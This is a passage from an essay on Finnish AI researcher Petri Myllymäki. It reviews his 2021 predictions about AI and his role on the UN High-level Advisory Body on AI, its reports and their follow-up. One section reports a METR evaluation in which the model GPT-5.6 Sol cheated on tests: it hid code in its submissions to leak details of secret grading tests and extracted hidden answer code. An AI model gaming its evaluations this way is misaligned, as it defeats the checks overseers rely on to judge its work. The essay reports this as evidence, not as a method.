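The claim about larger networks is more defensible, because the authors wrote only that more parameters would not "directly" produce more general AI. Much of the later progress did need more than larger networks. Newsroom America attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever leads to success. This works best where a computer can check the answer. Models also gained tools, and METR tests them with added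 software that lets them use tools and manages their work step by step. That fits the chapter's description of AI as one module in a larger system, although the learned module now handles far more of the system's work.

Even so, the claim was too strong when they made it. GPT-3 had much the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but more than a hundred times as many parameters. It could translate, answer questions and imitate different writers after reading a short instruction or a few examples. It did these things far better than GPT-2, in large part because it was bigger. The committee had seen some of this versatility when it questioned the two personas. GPT-3 would have been a harder test of the authors' argument than a go program.

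They could not have consulted METR's figures, because METR did not publish its method until March 2025. But Cotra notes in retrospect that models' horizons on software tasks had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. The trend had therefore begun by 2021, when those horizons were still very short.

### The three problems since 2021

Opacity is still a problem, even though many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. METR (2026) had access to this reasoning when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but could not settle on a firm time horizon because the result depended heavily on which attempts it detected and treated as cheating. If people could read a model's methods from its parameters, they would not need to search its work for signs of cheating.

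Ailisto and Myllymäki were right that a few rich companies would lead, but less right about why. The leading models METR has measured include some from Google, which fits their prediction. Others come from OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which began with a search engine or social network to supply personal data. Both could train language models largely on text from the public internet. METR's list also includes Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, so no single company has a monopoly.

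Money for computing has been a more important barrier than ownership of personal data. The chapter predicted the rising cost, but not that new companies would pay for it with investors' money instead of advertising. It gives no figure for what counts as alarming energy use, which makes that claim hard to check. Developers made AI more general mostly by using more data and computation, rather than by the route the chapter recommended.

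### A threat that arises by accident

Nothing so far contradicts the claim that a threatening strong AI is very unlikely to arise by accident, if "by accident" means while people are trying to build something else. But this was never the main concern. OpenAI and other companies are trying to build general AI on purpose, and the harder question is whether it will behave as they intend.

METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. METR added that the wording of the instructions can affect how often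 a model cheats.

Cheating on a programming test is far less serious than threatening humanity, but it shows that a company can deliberately build a capable general model and still get behavior it did not want. The chapter leaves out this possibility.

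## The UN advisory body and his views on AI governance, from 2023

Myllymäki began advising the UN two years after he and Ailisto wrote their chapter for the Finnish parliament. On October 26, 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres announced a High-level Advisory Body on AI that included Myllymäki. Its task was to recommend how countries should govern AI together.

### How the UN chose the members

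The UN originally planned for up to 32 experts, according to its *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. It chose 39 people from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations. An early notice, Adra's *Prof. Petri Myllymaki joins High-level United Nations Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the number as 38. The numbers differ because the body's terms of reference provide for 38 members and a "member Secretary".

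Governments nominated some candidates, and others answered a public call. The office of the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, chose the members with input from other UN organizations, according to Henshall (2023), in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*. It is not clear who nominated Myllymäki or why the UN chose him, though his years on Finnish government advisory groups would have been a natural qualification. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) describes him only as a full professor at the University of Helsinki. He was the only member from Finland and one of about 15 from universities and research institutes. Others worked for governments, charities, or companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. He and Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich were the body's two ELLIS Fellows (ELLIS, 2023).

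All the members served in a personal capacity, so Myllymäki did not represent Finland, his university or FCAI.

There is little evidence of what he worked on in the body. It had five working groups, on opportunities, risks, interoperability (making different countries' rules work together), norms and values, and international institutions. The interim report lists the groups but not their members. Asia Tech x Singapore's *Professor Petri Myllymäki* lists him for a session on responsible AI science at a technology conference in Singapore. The body held one of its three in-person meetings in Singapore in May 2024.

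### From the interim report to the final one

The UN AI Advisory Body published its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), less than two months after it started. The report described seven functions that someone would have to perform, from regular scientific assessment to monitoring risks and holding countries and companies to agreed norms, but did not yet propose any institutions. It estimated that scientific assessment might take 6 to 12 months to set up, while enforcement, verification and a shared emergency response would each take more than three years.

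The members then consulted more than 2,000 people. In May 2024, the UN surveyed about 350 experts on which harms from AI worried them most for the next 18 months. Experts from the Western group of countries worried most about damage to the integrity of information, and the others about governments' use of AI in armed conflict. Both groups ranked unintended actions by autonomous AI systems at or near the bottom, though experts from outside the Western group worried about them more. The respondents came largely from the UN's and the members' own networks, so their views may not represent those of AI experts in general.

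The UN AI Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on September 19, 2024, three days before UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The report contains seven recommendations.

The first was an international scientific panel on AI. Companies with large AI laboratories know far more about the technology than most governments do, and the panel was meant to narrow that gap. Independent experts would volunteer to write an annual report on AI's capabilities, its risks, and where scientists agree or disagree, as well as shorter reports when a new risk appeared. The panel was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research by others.

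The second was a policy dialogue on AI governance, open to all member states and held twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. Governments would compare their rules and discuss the panel's findings. They could also voluntarily report serious AI incidents that their own agencies could not handle.

The third was an AI standards exchange. The main international standards organizations had adopted 3 AI standards by 2018 and 117 by June 2024, but they had not agreed on definitions of words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". A program that decides on loans could therefore meet one standard of fairness and fail another. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality, and identify gaps.

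The advisory body recommended a capacity development network to link training centers around the world. The centers would teach public officials about AI governance and give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to computers and data. It also recommended a global fund for AI to help pay for this, with money, computing time and other contributions from governments and companies. The body noted that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. The aim was to put "a floor under the AI divide" by providing a minimum level of access. The body did not promise every country advanced computing, which even rich countries struggle to get.

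The sixth recommendation was a global framework for AI training data, with common definitions, standards for recording where data came from, and model contracts for sharing data across borders. For example, hospitals in several countries could use such a contract to pool records for training a diagnostic system. The framework would not create new legal rights over data.

The last was a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General. It would support the other six projects and coordinate the many UN agencies that already deal with AI.

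The body had also considered a new international AI agency with powers to inspect and enforce, but did not recommend one. The obvious precedent was the International Atomic Energy Agency. But nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, which may not be true of weapons based on AI. States also control much of the nuclear material, while companies develop the most powerful AI. The body thought governments might need such an agency if, for example, developers were about to build systems that nobody could control. It admitted that any response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to appear.

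None of this proves what Myllymäki himself thinks. Both reports carry a notice that they represent "a majority consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. He probably agreed with most of the final report, since he remained a member and later spoke well of the project, but he may have opposed any particular sentence or recommendation.

### What he said in his own name

The best source for his own views is *Even the digital world needs rules*, an interview he gave FCAI in December 2024. He had won the "AI Opinion Leader of the Year" award from AI Finland and Business Finland that October, according to the University of Helsinki's *AI awards presented to Elements of AI course, Serendip game*.

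He argued that the UN was the natural place for global AI governance because AI for everyone has to come from an inclusive process. He noted that countries of the Global South had made clear at the UN's Summit of the Future that September that they did not want an AI divide, in which some countries develop AI and profit from it while others only supply data and buy services. Myllymäki thought they were right to want to develop AI themselves, and pointed out that they represent most of the world's population.

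He also supported regulation, saying people had to stop pretending that "the normal rules of society don't apply in the digital world". He called the EU's AI Act, Data Act and laws on digital services and markets the right thing to do. He hoped Europe could regulate without harming innovation, but considered ground rules necessary for equality and democracy.

He added that even the United States was slowly following. That was too optimistic about the country as a whole, but less so about California, where the legislature passed a bill in 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents. Chow (2025), in *The UN's AI warnings grow louder*, describes the bill as a watered-down version of one the governor vetoed the year before.

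Myllymäki said that much of the body's discussion was about human rights, the law and cultural values. He learned there that people have a fundamental right to culture, which he explained as a right to one's language, religion and values. This gave him a reason to worry about dependence on a few Californian companies, which might not respect social and political concerns beyond technology.

He answered that small countries such as Finland should build AI services in their own languages and for their own cultures. They have less data, computing power and money than the largest companies, so they "need to be clever". He connected this to FCAI's research on AI that needs less data and energy.

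This answer is reasonable for Finland but harder to apply elsewhere. Finnish has few speakers, but Finland has the LUMI supercomputer, a strong research tradition and EU membership. A small, poor country may have the same reasons to want its own AI services but none of these advantages. The proposed fund and training network were meant for such countries.

The interview, as FCAI published it, does not discuss the possibility that people could lose control of AI. The advisory body, however, wrote in its interim report that nobody could rule out a "rogue AI" escaping control, and in its final report it mentioned people who feared human extinction. The interview is too short to show that Myllymäki thought these risks unimportant, but his stated reasons for regulating AI were about democracy, equality and rights.

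### Two claims in the interview article

According to the article, 119 of the UN's 193 member states belong to none of the large AI governance initiatives. The correct figure is 118, as in the press release for the final report (UN (2024)). The advisory body's regional counts also add up to 118: 48 countries in Africa, 44 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 1 in Eastern Europe. Every country in the Western group, which includes Finland, had joined at least one initiative. The article does not attribute the figure to Myllymäki, so the mistake may not be his.

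The body counted seven initiatives from outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and declarations from the AI summits in Britain and South Korea. FCAI's examples differ somewhat and include AI for Good, which a UN agency runs. The body did not count a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics or two General Assembly resolutions, so the 118 countries were absent from the seven initiatives but not from all international work on AI. The figure is good evidence that rich countries dominated the initiatives outside the UN, but it also makes the UN look more necessary than a count that included the UN's own agreements would.

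The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025) reports that the Global Digital Compact took up "several" of the seven recommendations. FCAI also wrote that the Compact included the seven, which is too strong if it means all seven in full. The OECD's entry is an imperfect source, as it gives October 2026 as the end of a body that the UN convened for 12 months in 2023. But its more cautious wording is supported by the fact that, a year after governments adopted the Compact, Guterres was only about to begin consultations on setting up the global fund.

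### Did his view of regulation change?

In 2022 Ailisto and Myllymäki warned the EU against heavy procedures, but also wanted its rules to protect basic values and citizens' rights. In 2024 Myllymäki began with the need for rules, then expressed hope for innovation.

This looks like a change of emphasis more than of position, because both concerns appear in both the 2022 chapter and the 2024 interview. When he and Ailisto wrote the chapter in 2021, the AI Act was a proposal that Finnish politicians could still influence, so it made sense to warn them about possible faults. By late 2024 it was law, he had just spent a year discussing human rights with people from 33 countries, and ChatGPT had shown how quickly a new AI product could spread. The comparison is imperfect, because Ailisto shares responsibility for the chapter and the interview is short.

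The 2022 advice was mostly about how Finland and Europe could succeed with AI. In 2024 he was also concerned with countries that had no part in making the rules.

He has still not said how much regulation would be too much. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire, until December 2027 at the earliest. This gives companies more time to prepare, which addresses the worry from 2022, but it also delays some of the ground rules he called necessary in 2024. It is unclear from his public statements whether he would put the preparation time or the ground rules first.

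### Criticism of the advisory body

The most obvious criticism of the body was that it had little power. Henshall made this point on the day Guterres announced it, though he added that its advice could shape a future UN agency. The members could only make recommendations, and the institutions they proposed would not be able to compel anyone either. When the UN began to set these up in 2025, Chow doubted that they would affect AI development, since UN advice does not bind Silicon Valley companies.

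The body replied that a larger institution would be hard to create, and that governments could start with a light structure and strengthen it if the risks grew. This is a fair account of what was politically possible, but it does not address the body's own worry about acting too late. Myllymäki offered a more modest defense in his interview. He thought it should be obvious that AI must respect human rights, but that repeating this in different settings makes the message stronger. Repetition may help to establish a norm, but it is less likely to restrain a company that expects to profit from breaking one.

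Reporters also asked about conflicts of interest, since some members worked for companies that the body's advice might affect. A senior UN official replied that impartiality would arise "organically" from the mixture of interests. The mixture made it hard for any one company to control the result, but several companies could still share an interest, such as weak enforcement. There is no evidence that a shared interest of this kind led the body to decide against an agency.

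The trade economist Hildegunn Kyvik Nordås made more detailed objections to the interim report in a commentary with the same title, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). She called it premature to state as fact that the benefits of AI were going mostly to a few countries, companies and people. Early studies had found that AI helped less experienced workers most, and she expected the gains to spread as AI became part of ordinary software. In the final report, the body wrote only that widening digital divides "could" limit the benefits to a few. It is not known whether her comment led to the change.

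She also thought that existing UN agencies could handle most of the work, with the World Intellectual Property Organization, for instance, dealing with copyright. The body agreed that these agencies were important, but replied in effect that each had a limited mandate and none covered AI as a whole. She argued partly that artificial general intelligence was probably decades away, so it made sense to govern AI one use at a time. That part of her argument is much weaker now that a single model can do many kinds of work. The case for leaving copyright to experts in copyright law is still good.

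### What the UN has set up since

Two of the seven recommendations have clearly led to new institutions. In September 2025, the UN launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states can discuss AI along with companies and civil society groups. Guterres said that, for the first time, every country would have a seat at the table. Myllymäki had argued for this kind of inclusive forum, though it gives countries no control over what the leading companies build.

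The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in 2025. On February 12, 2026, the Assembly appointed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, for three-year terms. This was almost 17 months after governments adopted the Compact. The advisory body had estimated that setting up scientific assessment would take 6 to 12 months. The panel will report every year on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and present its findings at the Global Dialogue, according to CHIA, a research center at the University of Cambridge.

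Anna Korhonen, the director of that center, is a Finnish member of the panel. UNRIC, the UN's regional information center, announced her appointment in *Anna Korhonen appointed for UN panel on Artificial Intelligence*, which does not mention Myllymäki. He is therefore probably not a member, and he has no known role in the Global Dialogue.

The UN has also partly acted on the proposal for an AI office. Its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies helped review candidates for the panel, and the advisory body had suggested recruiting the panel as one of the AI office's first jobs.
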